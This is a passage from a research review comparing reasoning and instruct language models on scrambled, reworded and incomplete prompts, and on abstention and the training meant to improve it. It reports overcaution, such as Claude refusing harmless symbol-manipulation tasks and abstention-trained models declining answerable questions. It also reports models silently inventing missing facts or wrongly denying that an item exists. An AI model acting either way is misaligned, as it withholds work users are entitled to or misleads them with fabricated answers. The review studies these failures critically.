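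Results for speech-recognition errors are similarly mixed. *agentic-ger* (2026) asked models to correct technical terms in transcripts of long recordings. Thinking helped Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma4-31B with both speech recognisers and in both languages tested. On Chinese transcripts from the Whisper recogniser, the share of errors removed was 8.5 points higher with thinking for Qwen3.8-27B, but 9.7 points lower for a third model, listed as Max. Max had been the best of the three without thinking. Because this experiment measures repair directly, it is useful evidence that thinking can help a model work out what a damaged word should be. It didn't include error-free transcripts, so it can't show whether errors reduce performance more with thinking than without.

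There seems to be no test that compares a model with thinking on and off on prompts containing scanning errors. Real scans would be harder than the simulated errors that Llama-3.3-70B handled well. *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs in Question Answering on Multilingual Noisy OCR Data* (2025) found that errors from scanned French texts lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 19.6%, and that German texts, where the scans were worse, caused the largest losses.

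## What happens when the text is complete but rearranged or badly formatted?

In the most thorough test of reversible rearrangements, some reasoning models lost almost no accuracy and others lost about half, but the test included no instruct models. In the best matched comparison, which used prompts containing several problems at once, small reasoning models lost more than their instruct counterparts. Ordinary formatting changes seem to do less harm than early studies suggested.

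### Thirteen reversible rearrangements

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, rewrote the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways. Three of these change the wording, for instance by putting "not not" before numbers and adjectives. Three interleave the problem with a second one, and three reverse the order of sentences, words or letters. The other four write the text into a grid. Here is the sprint problem with its words in reverse order:

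*week? a in run he does metres many How week. a times 3 metres, 60 of sprints 3 runs James*

With the letters of each word reversed, it becomes:

*semaJ snur 3 stnirps fo 06 ,sertem 3 semit a .keew woH ynam sertem seod eh nur ni a ?keew*

The "vertical snake" writes the text down the first column of a grid, up the second, down the third and so on. This is the problem's first sentence in five rows:

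```
Js s trme.
an3toeeisk
mu nfmst e
ersi  , ae
s pr60 3 w
```

Each prompt explains the rule in plain English and tells the model to restore the problem before solving it. (The "not not" version needs no rule.) A model that follows the instructions will read 06 as 60. Golikov and colleagues also wrote programs that undo each rearrangement, to confirm that no information was lost.

GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% of its accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Among the open models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking lost 47% and Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B lost 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified these prompts as attempts to bypass its restrictions, but they didn't test this. The refusals don't show that Claude would have failed to solve the problems.

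The averages hide large differences between rearrangements. All the models coped fairly well with changed wording, but the open models did much worse when a rearrangement split words into separate characters, which also breaks up the tokens they normally read. Qwen3 and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 0% when the letters of two problems alternated. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% with the horizontal snake, which reverses every second line, and 65% with the vertical snake. Qwen3 scored 16% with the horizontal snake and about 1% with the vertical one.

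### What the gap between models shows

Golikov and colleagues capped responses at 32,000 tokens and counted any response that reached the cap as wrong. The cap matters more for rearranged prompts, because the model has to write out the restored problem before it starts on the mathematics. In Althoubi's tests, a similar cap cut off some responses even to ordinary AIME problems.

The 32,000-token cap seems to explain some failures better than others, based on the token counts in the paper's appendix. Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens on problems written around the edge of a rectangle and solved none of them, so many of its responses probably hit the cap. Qwen3 averaged only 13,000 tokens on the vertical snake, so at most about 40% of its responses could have reached the cap, and most of its failures there must have had another cause.

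Golikov and colleagues describe long, unproductive responses like these as a failure specific to open reasoning models. All eight models in the benchmark are reasoning models, and GPT-5.4 and Claude ran at their highest effort settings. The results therefore show a gap between reasoning models, but they don't show whether an instruct model's performance would drop more or less.

The benchmark also doesn't measure restoration on its own, so we can't tell how often a model recovered the problem and then failed to solve it. A useful extension would be to run the Instruct version of the same Qwen3-30B model on the same prompts and score the restored text separately from the answer.

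### Several problems in one response

In a second experiment, Golikov and colleagues gave the models several ordinary problems in one prompt, with no decoding needed. They asked for an answer to each problem but scored only the last, and they raised the cap to 128,000 tokens. All five open models became less accurate on the last problem as more problems preceded it. The three commercial models lost less accuracy, but they were tested only on single problems and on sets of four.

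The paper attributes the decline to "attention dilution", meaning that earlier reasoning draws attention away from the current problem. To measure this, Golikov and colleagues looked at three open models as they solved the fourth problem in a prompt. If *A*(*t*, *j*) is the attention that token *t* pays to an earlier token *j*, the share that goes to a region *R* of the text is

*μ*(*R*, *t*) = Σ *A*(*t*, *j*), summed over every *j* in *R*

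In the middle and late layers, 10% to 16.5% of the attention from the fourth solution's tokens went to the three earlier problems and their solutions. These figures are averages over those tokens and all the attention heads in a layer.

That isn't much, since the earlier problems would receive 3 ln(4/3), or about 86%, on average if the four solutions were equally long and the model spread its attention evenly. So the models were already ignoring most of the earlier text. Golikov and colleagues don't report that wrong answers came with more attention to earlier problems, or that blocking this attention restored accuracy. The decline in accuracy is evidence that something goes wrong, but the attention figures don't establish the cause.

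Longer context and earlier mistakes are two other possible causes. To separate them, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and edited the record of the models' earlier answers (*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*). Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone did some harm. Adding mistakes to the record lowered accuracy further, but had little effect on thinking models. The record held short answers, so the experiment doesn't rule out interference from long chains of thought. It does count against the idea that errors in earlier text generally mislead reasoning models more than instruct models.

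*REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on both reasoning and instruct models, with up to 12 problems in a prompt, and scored every answer. The test includes three matched pairs, each made up of a DeepSeek distilled model and a Qwen instruct model that share a base. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with one problem per prompt and with several. The two smaller instruct models are specialised for mathematics.

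| Size | R1-Distill-Qwen | Share lost | Qwen2.5 instruct | Share lost | Extra drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.9 → 27.5 | 52% | 47.5 → 30.5 | 36% | +12.5 |
| 7B | 71.9 → 44.0 | 39% | 53.0 → 35.1 | 34% | +10.0 |
| 32B | 81.9 → 71.4 | 13% | 54.9 → 46.6 | 15% | +2.3 |

At the two smaller sizes, the reasoning model lost more than the instruct model, both in points and as a share of its score. At 32B, it lost slightly more points but a smaller share of its score. The 32B reasoning model lost much more on programming problems, falling from 55.6% to 26.7% on LiveCodeBench, while the instruct model fell only from 26.9% to 24.0%.

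Raising the token cap from 32,000 to 128,000 changed the 7B and 32B reasoning models' scores by less than a point on every mathematics benchmark, so the cap doesn't explain the losses in mathematics. The scoring method explains a little more of them, since the 7B model gained up to 5 points when a language model rather than a script extracted its answers.

How a model divides its effort among the questions seems to matter more. DeepSeek-R1 often concentrated on the first question and skipped others, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B spent much of its reasoning on the first. Two 1.5B reasoning models, R1-Distill and L1-Qwen-1.5B-Max, scored 83.4% on MATH500 with one problem per prompt. With nine problems per prompt, R1-Distill scored 22.4%, while L1-Qwen-1.5B-Max, whose training rewarded shorter reasoning, scored 67.1%. This suggests that long-winded reasoning causes much of the loss, and that a model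 can reason well more briefly.

*R-Horizon* (2025) also found that models stopped early and spent too many tokens on the first problems. Skipped problems could therefore explain part of the decline that Golikov and colleagues attribute to attention. It remains plausible that earlier reasoning interferes with later reasoning, but neither experiment isolates that effect. Both experiments also give the model more work rather than a damaged version of the same problem.

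### Separators, labels and templates

Everyday formatting changes are much smaller. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses typical ones, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS", doubling a colon, or replacing "A." with "A)". In 2023, before the first reasoning models came out, Sclar and colleagues introduced FormatSpread, a method for measuring how much a model's score varies across equivalent formats. They found differences of up to 76 points, according to *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025). *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that this sensitivity appeared in open models whose prompts included worked examples.

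Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this variation comes from the scoring. They tested seven instruct models with 12 prompt templates. A common way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the answer options, without letting it write a reply. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its answers and another language model marked them, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

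Careful scoring scripts can also avoid the problem. The script for MATH recognises equivalent formulas, and its rankings of the seven models were about as stable across templates as the language-model judge's. Language-model judges can also be inconsistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges chose the better of two responses, which is a harder task than comparing an answer with a key. When the judging prompt was reworded, one judge made the same choice on only 8 of 10 questions and the other on only 7.

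Formatting can change whether a model answers a question correctly even when its average score is stable. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The mark, right or wrong, was the same under every template for only 68% of the questions on MATH and 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

None of this shows whether reasoning models are more or less sensitive to such changes than instruct models. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) is one of the few tests to cover both fast and thinking modes. It asked commercial models which way the symbols on eye charts pointed, using two wordings of the prompt. Grok gave the same answer under both wordings on 42% of charts in fast mode and 100% in thinking mode. Gemini's agreement fell from 75% in fast mode to 50% in thinking mode.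 The percentages are consistent with a sample of only about a dozen charts, and some answers also changed when a different person ran the same prompt.

A missing chat template, the set of markers that wraps the user's message, can do more damage than an unusual separator. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that leaving out the template lowered accuracy, particularly for instruction-tuned models. Because Qwen3's template also switches thinking on and off, a faulty one might put the model in the wrong mode. A test of broken templates would need to check which mode the model was in before attributing any loss of accuracy to the format.

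There is little evidence on broken markup. Golikov and colleagues inserted spaces into some LaTeX commands (the code that typesets formulas) and replaced line breaks with semicolons, because reversing the raw text could have created hidden control characters. They made the same changes to the clean prompts, so their benchmark doesn't measure the effect of broken markup.

### The same problem in different words

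In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) changed the wording of 130 competition problems but kept the numbers and answers. A problem about dog walkers, for example, became one about book collectors. They made four versions of each problem and tested 34 models, including two pairs in which Microsoft trained the reasoning model from the instruct model.

| Model | Original problems | Reworded problems | Drop (points) |
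|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 48.3 | 48.6 | −0.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 81.5 | 78.5 | 3.1 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 26.8 | 28.7 | −1.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 70.0 | 63.9 | 6.1 |

The extra drops are 3.4 and 8.0 points. With only 130 original problems, each has a standard error of about 6 points if we treat the scores as independent, so neither is clearly different from zero. The instruct models, especially Phi-4-mini-instruct, also started from lower scores and so had less room to drop.

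Kirtane and colleagues say that the scores of Qwen's "Thinking" models generally drop more than those of their non-thinking counterparts, but only one of the two such pairs in their results fits this pattern. Rewording lowered the 30B Thinking model's score by 5.1 points and its counterpart's by 1.1, but it lowered the 4B Thinking model's score by 2.8 points and its counterpart's by 5.2. The counterparts are hybrids that think by default, and they scored above 80% on the original problems, so thinking was probably on. If so, both comparisons are between reasoning models. The 14,000-token cap may also have cut off the Thinking models more often.

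### Worked examples in the prompt

Worked examples used to reliably improve a model's answers, as they did for GPT-3.5-Turbo in the compression tests. But when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it warned that examples could lower the model's accuracy and evaluated it without them. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better examples would fix this. The researchers gave five reasoning models prompts containing R1's own solutions to closely related problems.

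Adding examples lowered accuracy for all five models, and adding more lowered it further. On AIME 2025, one example lowered accuracy by about 6–16%, and three lowered it by as much as 35%. On GPQA Diamond, three examples lowered it by only 4–8%. *Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (2025) also found that each added example reduced the accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GPQA Diamond, and that bare question-and-answer pairs reduced it most.

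Wang and colleagues argue that models copy steps from an example even when the new problem needs a different method, but one of their illustrations is mistaken. The new problem is about numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. They fault the model for copying the idea that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions each add up to 18, which is in fact correct. The digits total 36, so the two sums must differ by an even number, and divisibility by 11 requires that difference to be a multiple of 11. The difference is therefore 0 or 22. It can't be 22, because four different digits would have to add up to 7, and the smallest possible total is 10. The error doesn't affect the measured losses, but it weakens the case that copying caused them.

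*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports the opposite effect, with a single example greatly improving several R1-distilled models' scores on AIME 2024. The reported gain for the 32B model was 467%, which is possible only if it scored below 18% without an example. Pan and colleagues measured 72.9% for the same model and benchmark, so a problem with the set-up probably caused the low starting score.

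Examples don't seem to help recent instruct models much either. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that examples no longer improve reasoning in strong models and mainly teach the expected answer format. Given this and the losses on AIME, examples may hurt reasoning models more. But the studies used different examples and benchmarks, and long solutions written by R1 might hurt an instruct model just as much.

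## What do the two kinds of model do when a needed fact is missing?

When a problem lacks a fact needed to solve it, reasoning models usually abstain less often than comparable instruct models, and they write much more before they reply. The evidence for this is more consistent than the evidence on compression or typos, but OpenAI's o1 is an exception, and the size of the difference depends on what counts as abstaining.

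### Four sets of incomplete problems

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, give a formal definition. Let *P* be a problem's premises, *Q* its question, and *F*(*P*, *Q*) the set of answers to *Q* that follow logically from *P*. Removing one premise from *P* leaves *P′*. The result is a missing-premise problem if

|*F*(*P*, *Q*)| = 1 and |*F*(*P′*, *Q*)| ≠ 1

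where the bars count the answers in a set. With all its premises, the sprint problem has one answer, 540. Without the 60, no number follows from what remains, so the count is zero.

They built four sets of unanswerable problems.

| Dataset | Problems | What makes them unanswerable | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiP-Formula | 50 | The formula contains an undefined variable | What is the value of ln(*a* + *b*)? |
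| MiP-SVAMP | 300 | The question belongs to a different story | A story about cookies that ends by asking about pencils |
| MiP-GSM8K | 582 | One number is missing from a word problem | The sprint problem without one of its numbers |
| MiP-MATH | 58 | One premise is missing from a competition problem | How many students take physics, given an incomplete survey |

Only the last two sets follow the definition exactly, and they include the complete originals for comparison. People checked the GSM8K set and removed problems that were still solvable. GPT-4o then judged from the last two paragraphs of each response whether the model had abstained. These are the results on GSM8K.

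| Model | Kind | Abstained when incomplete | Average tokens, complete → incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Reasoning | 55.7% | 348 → 838 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Instruct | 54.5% | 156 → 103 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Instruct | 53.8% | 148 → 131 |
| Phi-3-medium | Instruct | 47.8% | 216 → 210 |
| GPT-4o | Instruct | 46.9% | 212 → 202 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruct | 44.0% | 246 → 219 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 40.0% | 449 → 762 |
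| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 24.6% | 519 → 2,302 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 23.7% | 384 → 1,516 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 16.5% | 1,226 → 3,246 |
| s1.1-32B | Reasoning | 16.0% | 1,896 → 5,024 |

Most of the models abstained on 1% or less of the complete problems, so the instruct models' higher abstention rates don't reflect a general reluctance to answer. But even the best model answered more than 40% of the incomplete problems.

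The closest match is between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which share a base model. The reasoning model abstained 19.4 points less often, with a standard error of about 2.7 points if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. The table also includes s1.1, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that abstained 28 points less often than the original.

The gap between these related models varies across the other datasets. On the mismatched stories, the instruct model abstained 98.3% of the time, the R1-distilled model 88.3% and s1.1 57.0%. On the formulas, the instruct and distilled models abstained at similar rates (44% and 42%), but the distilled model averaged 12,911 tokens and the instruct model 285. The competition problems are too few to show much, since the instruct model's lead over the distilled one (15.4% against 5.8%) is a difference of only five problems.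 These percentages fit a total of 52 problems rather than the stated 58.

The results for o1 show that a model can produce a long chain of thought and still abstain. o1 had the highest abstention rate on the GSM8K problems, tied for the highest on the mismatched stories, and came second to Gemma-2-27B on the other two sets. Its responses to incomplete GSM8K problems were still more than twice as long as its responses to complete ones.

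Every reasoning model in the table wrote more when a fact was missing, while every instruct model wrote slightly less. DeepSeek-R1 spent thousands of tokens on the question "What is the value of a?" and answered 2. Some of the longest averages may partly reflect the test settings, because Fan and colleagues ran the open models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and tends to make long chains of reasoning repetitive. They also report identical lengths for two reasoning models, s1.1 and QwQ-32B, on the complete problems in each dataset, so one set of figures is probably a copying error.

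### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

The extra text often expresses hesitation. On incomplete GSM8K problems, DeepSeek-R1 used words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about 45 times per response, compared with about 4 times on complete ones.

Fan and colleagues also had GPT-4o read each chain of thought paragraph by paragraph and mark the first one in which the model doubted that the problem could be solved. DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt in 95.5% of its responses, on average in the second paragraph, but abstained in only 16.5%. For s1.1 the figures were 100% and 16.0%. They conclude that the models can recognise a missing premise but don't "dare" to abstain.

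The figures for doubt are probably too high. GPT-4o judged whether a paragraph expressed suspicion that the answer depended on an unspecified condition, and a passing remark could meet that standard. Its judgments were unstable enough that the team ran the check three times. The team also doesn't report how often the same models expressed doubt about complete problems. If a model expresses doubt about nearly every problem, its doubt about an incomplete one doesn't show that it detected the missing fact.

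A later study found much less detection. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how often a chain explicitly recognised that information was missing, and then what share of those cases ended in abstention:

abstention after detection = abstention rate / detection rate

Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking detected that a fact was missing in 52.9% of incomplete problems and abstained in 21.1%, so it abstained in 40% of the problems where it detected the gap. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected the gap in 45.3% and abstained in 18.6%, or 41% of the problems where it detected the gap. The 40% and 41% figures assume that a model never abstains without detecting the gap, and a manual check of 200 abstentions found no exceptions.

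On these figures, reasoning models fail to notice about half of the missing facts, and when they do notice one, they still answer about 60% of the time. Neither study measured how often instruct models notice missing facts, so it isn't clear whether instruct models abstain more because they notice more of them or because they are more likely to abstain once they notice one.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) looks beyond the written chain of thought and argues that reasoning models have an internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable, even when they fail to abstain from answering an unsolvable one.

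Instruct models can also invent a missing fact. In *Benchmarking Reasoning Robustness in Large Language Models*, Yu, Jing and colleagues (2025) deleted a 3 from a problem, and DeepSeek-V3, an instruct model, supplied it anyway. They attribute such cases to patterns memorized in training.

To test whether fine-tuning can transfer the habit from one model to another, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DeepSeek-R1's responses to the 50 undefined formulas, then tested it on GSM8K. Its responses became longer, especially on incomplete problems, and it abstained less often. R1 had abstained on only three of the formulas, so most of the training examples presumably showed it answering an unanswerable question. The team didn't train a control model on 50 of R1's responses to complete problems, so we can't tell whether the long chains or the unwarranted answers caused the harm.

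### Beyond missing numbers

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They include questions with false premises, questions whose answers nobody knows and questions about events after the model's training. The paper compares s1.1-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In both pairs, the reasoning model was trained from the instruct model, so the comparison isolates the effect of reasoning training better than most.

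The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They also did worse on mathematics and science, the subjects reasoning training concentrates on. Kirichenko and colleagues made those questions unanswerable by removing everything before the final question, which is far easier to spot than one missing number. The sprint problem, for example, would become just *How many metres does he run in a week?*

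The test stopped each chain of reasoning after 4,000 tokens and forced the model to answer. That limit would have interrupted many of s1.1's chains, since the model averaged 5,024 tokens on the incomplete GSM8K problems in the earlier study. The interruptions don't seem to explain the result, because raising the limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens didn't make s1.1 abstain more. Its abstention rate stayed about the same on GSM8K and fell on another set of incomplete word problems, while its accuracy on complete problems improved. R1-Distill-Llama-70B showed the same trend. Raising o1's reasoning effort had mixed effects.

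Part of the loss may come from training that rewards correct answers, which can favour guessing over admitting ignorance. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a model family with a published checkpoint for each training stage. Overall abstention improved with supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, then fell after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. But when the problem's context lacked needed information, abstention had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Ordinary instruction training may therefore have done some of the harm in these cases before reinforcement learning began.

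They also found that o1 did not generally abstain more than GPT-4o across the 20 datasets, though it did on some of them. o1's lead on missing numbers doesn't seem to extend to unanswerable questions in general.

### Do newer reasoning models still abstain less?

The models in both 2025 studies are now old. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested six pairs of reasoning and instruct models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters each. Most are newer, including the reasoning and instruct versions of Qwen3-4B-2507, Olmo-3.1-32B and Phi-4-mini. One pair, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is from the same generation as the models in the 2025 studies. Half of the questions came from AbstentionBench. The other half came from GSM8K and from QuestBench, a 2025 benchmark by Li, Kim and Wang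 that removes one variable from a GSM8K problem to test whether models can ask for it.

They conclude that reasoning models still abstain worse than instruct models. They base this on the gap between a model's accuracy on answerable questions and its abstention rate on unanswerable ones, which was larger in the reasoning models by 1.67 on the log-odds scale (95% interval 1.54 to 1.80).

A larger gap between accuracy and abstention doesn't necessarily mean less abstention, though. Suppose, with invented figures, that an instruct model answers 60% of complete questions correctly and abstains on 75% of incomplete ones, while its reasoning counterpart scores 85% and 75%. The gap changes from −15 to +10 points even though both models abstain equally often. In the paper's actual results, the instruct models did better at abstaining than at answering, a pattern driven by four of the six pairs. Some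 of them may also have abstained too readily, especially as the prompt warned every model that information might be missing. A table of abstention rates on both kinds of question would show whether they did, but the paper gives the scores for each pair only in a chart.

The warning may also have kept the chains short, because it included an instruction to stop reasoning as soon as the model found a gap. The four reasoning models that Tsvilodub and colleagues later fine-tuned averaged 1,055 tokens on answerable questions and 1,261 on unanswerable ones, an increase of 20%. Without a warning, DeepSeek-R1's responses had grown by 165%. The four models found the gap within about the first quarter of the chain but still wrote a good deal afterwards. In a small experiment, 83 people took about the same time on both kinds of question and recognised unanswerable ones more reliably than the reasoning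 models did.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) is the best test so far of switching thinking on and off. It tested 13 models in both modes on 300 questions about features added to the video game *Minecraft* after the date of the documents the models could search. When the models had no documents, thinking significantly lowered the rate of correct abstention in eight of them, by 14 points on average, and significantly raised it in none.

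Many of the lost abstentions became denials. Asked how much protection copper horse armour provides, Qwen3-32B with thinking on claimed that the game had no such item, so the protection was 0. The armour exists, and the answer is 4. Thakur and colleagues count this reply as a failure because the model had no way of knowing whether the item existed. The finding about thinking changes under a more lenient rule that counts denials as abstentions. Even under the stricter rule, the effect of thinking varied between models when they received five passages of documentation.

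These questions also differ from a word problem with a deleted number. The answer about copper armour exists in newer documents, and a model could reasonably treat its list of the game's items as complete. In the word problem, no outside information would supply the length of James's sprints, and there is no unfamiliar item whose existence a model could deny. The result therefore supports the pattern but does not directly test a missing premise.

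*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) is a possible counterexample. It withheld either the image or the text from models that normally use both. Thinking made the models more likely to say that their input was insufficient, and those claims were correct at least as often as without thinking. The evidence comes from only two models, because two others lost up to 99% of their thinking responses to truncation and repetition. In a test on films, the models called only 24.1% of inputs insufficient even with thinking on, although restoring the missing part changed 78.4% of their answers.

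None of these studies compares the largest current commercial models with and without thinking on problems that lack a premise. Among open models of up to about 32 billion parameters, reasoning models probably still abstain less than instruct models in 2026, but the newer evidence doesn't show how large the difference is when a single fact is missing.

### Is a stated assumption a failure?

A user who asks how long a 300-mile drive takes would probably prefer "five hours at 60 miles an hour" to a request for the speed. The assumption is ordinary and easy to correct. A test that marks every such reply as a failure to abstain would penalise helpful behaviour, and reasoning models may be especially likely to find an assumption that makes a problem solvable.

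Many of the test problems, however, can't be solved by making an ordinary assumption. In one, Kyle bought a book for $19.50 after a discount, and the model has to find the original price without being told the discount. GPT-4o explained what was missing and asked for it, while DeepSeek-R1 considered whether a 25% discount might be standard. Given a formula that added the Greek letters gamma and xi without defining them, s1.1 wrote more than 67 paragraphs and answered 63, because the letters stand for 3 and 60 in Greek numerals. It explained this interpretation, but few users would find the answer useful.

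The scoring rules also differ between studies. For the undefined formulas, Fan and colleagues instructed the judge to count a formula with variables as an answer. A model could therefore fail by replying to "What is the value of ln(*a* + *b*)?" with a correct statement in terms of *a* and *b*, so DeepSeek-R1's 6% abstention rate on that set may underrate the model. On GSM8K, the judge received only the last two paragraphs, so it could miss an assumption stated earlier in the answer.

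AbstentionBench has a more generous rule that counts expressions of uncertainty, caveats and partial answers as abstention. Reasoning models still abstained less under that rule, so strict scoring can't fully explain the gap. The judge was a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time. A better scale would distinguish between making up a missing fact without telling the user and making an assumption the user can see. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) uses five categories, illustrated here with the sprint problem.

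| Category | Example reply |
|---|---|
| Silent hallucination | 540 metres. |
| Explicit assumption | 540 metres, assuming each sprint is 60 metres. |
| Abstention | The problem doesn't give enough information. |
| Conditional answer | Nine times the length of one sprint. |
| Request for the fact | How long is each sprint? |

It treats the last two categories as better than a bare refusal, because the user learns exactly what is missing. Applying these categories to matched pairs would show how often a reasoning model's answer contains an undisclosed invented fact, which a single abstention rate can't show.

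A separate scoring problem arises when a model mentions the gap in its chain of thought but leaves it out of the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues normally scored only the final answer. When they also showed the judge the chain, it contained much more expressed uncertainty from reasoning models, but the judge more often mistook responses to answerable questions for abstentions. Precision fell especially sharply for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work.

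Scoring the final answer therefore makes more sense if the aim is to protect the user. Many services hide the chain, and a program that extracts 540 from a response discards any doubts that came before it. The chain is still useful for finding out why a model failed.

### What abstention training gains and costs

Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt that described when to abstain, and it raised abstention in both kinds of model without a significant loss of precision. Gu and colleagues compared a similar instruction with two forms of reinforcement learning.

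Their plain version rewarded a model for abstaining on incomplete problems and for answering complete ones correctly, and penalised it for abstaining on complete ones. Their own method, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model decide whether a problem is answerable before trying to solve it. If the model decides it isn't, it must stop and abstain. Training starts by having the model imitate 1,091 examples in this format, then adds rewards for following the format and for acting consistently with the initial decision. A small additional reward term favours shorter responses when the model wrongly answers an incomplete problem.

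The table shows the share of incomplete problems on which each model abstained, followed by the share of complete problems it answered correctly. The test combined held-out problems from Fan and colleagues' data with four parts of AbstentionBench, including medical questions.

| Method | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B: abstained | Correct | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking: abstained | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
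| Original model | 18.6 | 91.8 | 21.1 | 97.5 |
| Instruction only | 52.7 | 89.1 | 65.8 | 94.0 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 52.7 | 90.3 | 63.6 | 96.1 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5 | 86.8 | 72.4 | 93.4 |

Judge-Then-Solve made both models act on over 99% of the gaps they detected. The R1-distilled model's detection rate rose from 45.3% to 88.7%, while Qwen3's reached 72.9%, almost exactly its rate with the instruction and no training. Nearly all of Qwen3's remaining failures are therefore gaps it didn't detect.

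The cost was that the trained models declined to answer 7.6% and 5.3% of the complete problems, whereas the originals answered all of them. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often prompts are incomplete. If *q* is the share of incomplete prompts and both kinds of failure count equally, Judge-Then-Solve improves on the original Qwen3 model when

51.3*q* > 4.1(1 − *q*)

which means when *q* exceeds about 7%. Compared with plain reinforcement learning, which cost Qwen3 only 1.4 points on complete problems, it comes out ahead only when more than about 23% of prompts are incomplete. In medicine, where an invented fact can do far more harm than an unnecessary question, the threshold would be lower.

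Training on incomplete problems didn't seem to make the models worse at hard mathematics. After plain reinforcement learning, one of the two models solved 2 more of 450 olympiad-level problems and the other solved 5 more, when allowed eight attempts at each problem. These changes are too small to count as an improvement.

Tsvilodub and colleagues use a reward called SURE, which targets the text a model writes after it has found the gap. If a chain has *n* sentences and first mentions missing information in sentence *k*, the reward is

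*r* = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise. A model that finds the gap in sentence 10 of 40 and eventually abstains gets 0.625. If it stops at sentence 12 instead, it gets about 0.92. The last term is zero when the chain never mentions a gap. A model that misses the gap and invents an answer therefore gets 0.5, while one that finds it in sentence 10 of 40 and then answers anyway gets only 0.125. The reward discourages a model from ignoring a gap it has found, but on its own this term could also discourage it from mentioning one.

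SURE improved abstention by 14.7% on average across four models and shortened reasoning chains by 44%. Accuracy on answerable questions reportedly fell by 3 points, compared with 9 points under a simple length penalty. The loss may be larger on arithmetic. The paper's table on training lists Qwen3-4B's accuracy on complete GSM8K problems as 95.4% after 20 training steps and 76.2% after 200, while abstention fell from 76.6% to 72.6%. Either the longer training seriously damaged the model or the two rows come from different test sets.

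Another approach leaves the model's weights unchanged and reads its internal state. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* trains a simple classifier on that state. When the classifier predicts that a question is unanswerable, the method stops the reasoning and tells the model to abstain. Tsvilodub and colleagues tried this on a Qwen3 reasoning model that had already received their warning prompt. Abstention on unanswerable questions barely changed (79.2% against 79.4%), and the model refused 33.3% of answerable questions. With SURE, it abstained on 83.4% of unanswerable questions and refused 18.4% of answerable ones.

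The drop in attempts at answerable questions can be much larger still. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained to abstain. With documents to consult, it abstained correctly on 89.3% of the unanswerable *Minecraft* questions, up from 35.7% for the original model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The two other abstention-trained models also abstained more and attempted less. All three were on or near the same trade-off between abstaining and answering as ordinary models, so the training had mostly made them more cautious, not much better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

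## Does the difference persist in conversations and agent tasks?

Reasoning models tend to abstain less often on single questions, but this doesn't consistently put them at a disadvantage in longer tasks. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling a tool such as a database lookup, reading the result and choosing what to do next. When the same models ran as agents with thinking on and off, noise did about equal harm either way. Agents often get a second chance that a single-question test doesn't offer, because they can repeat a failed call or ask the user for a missing date.

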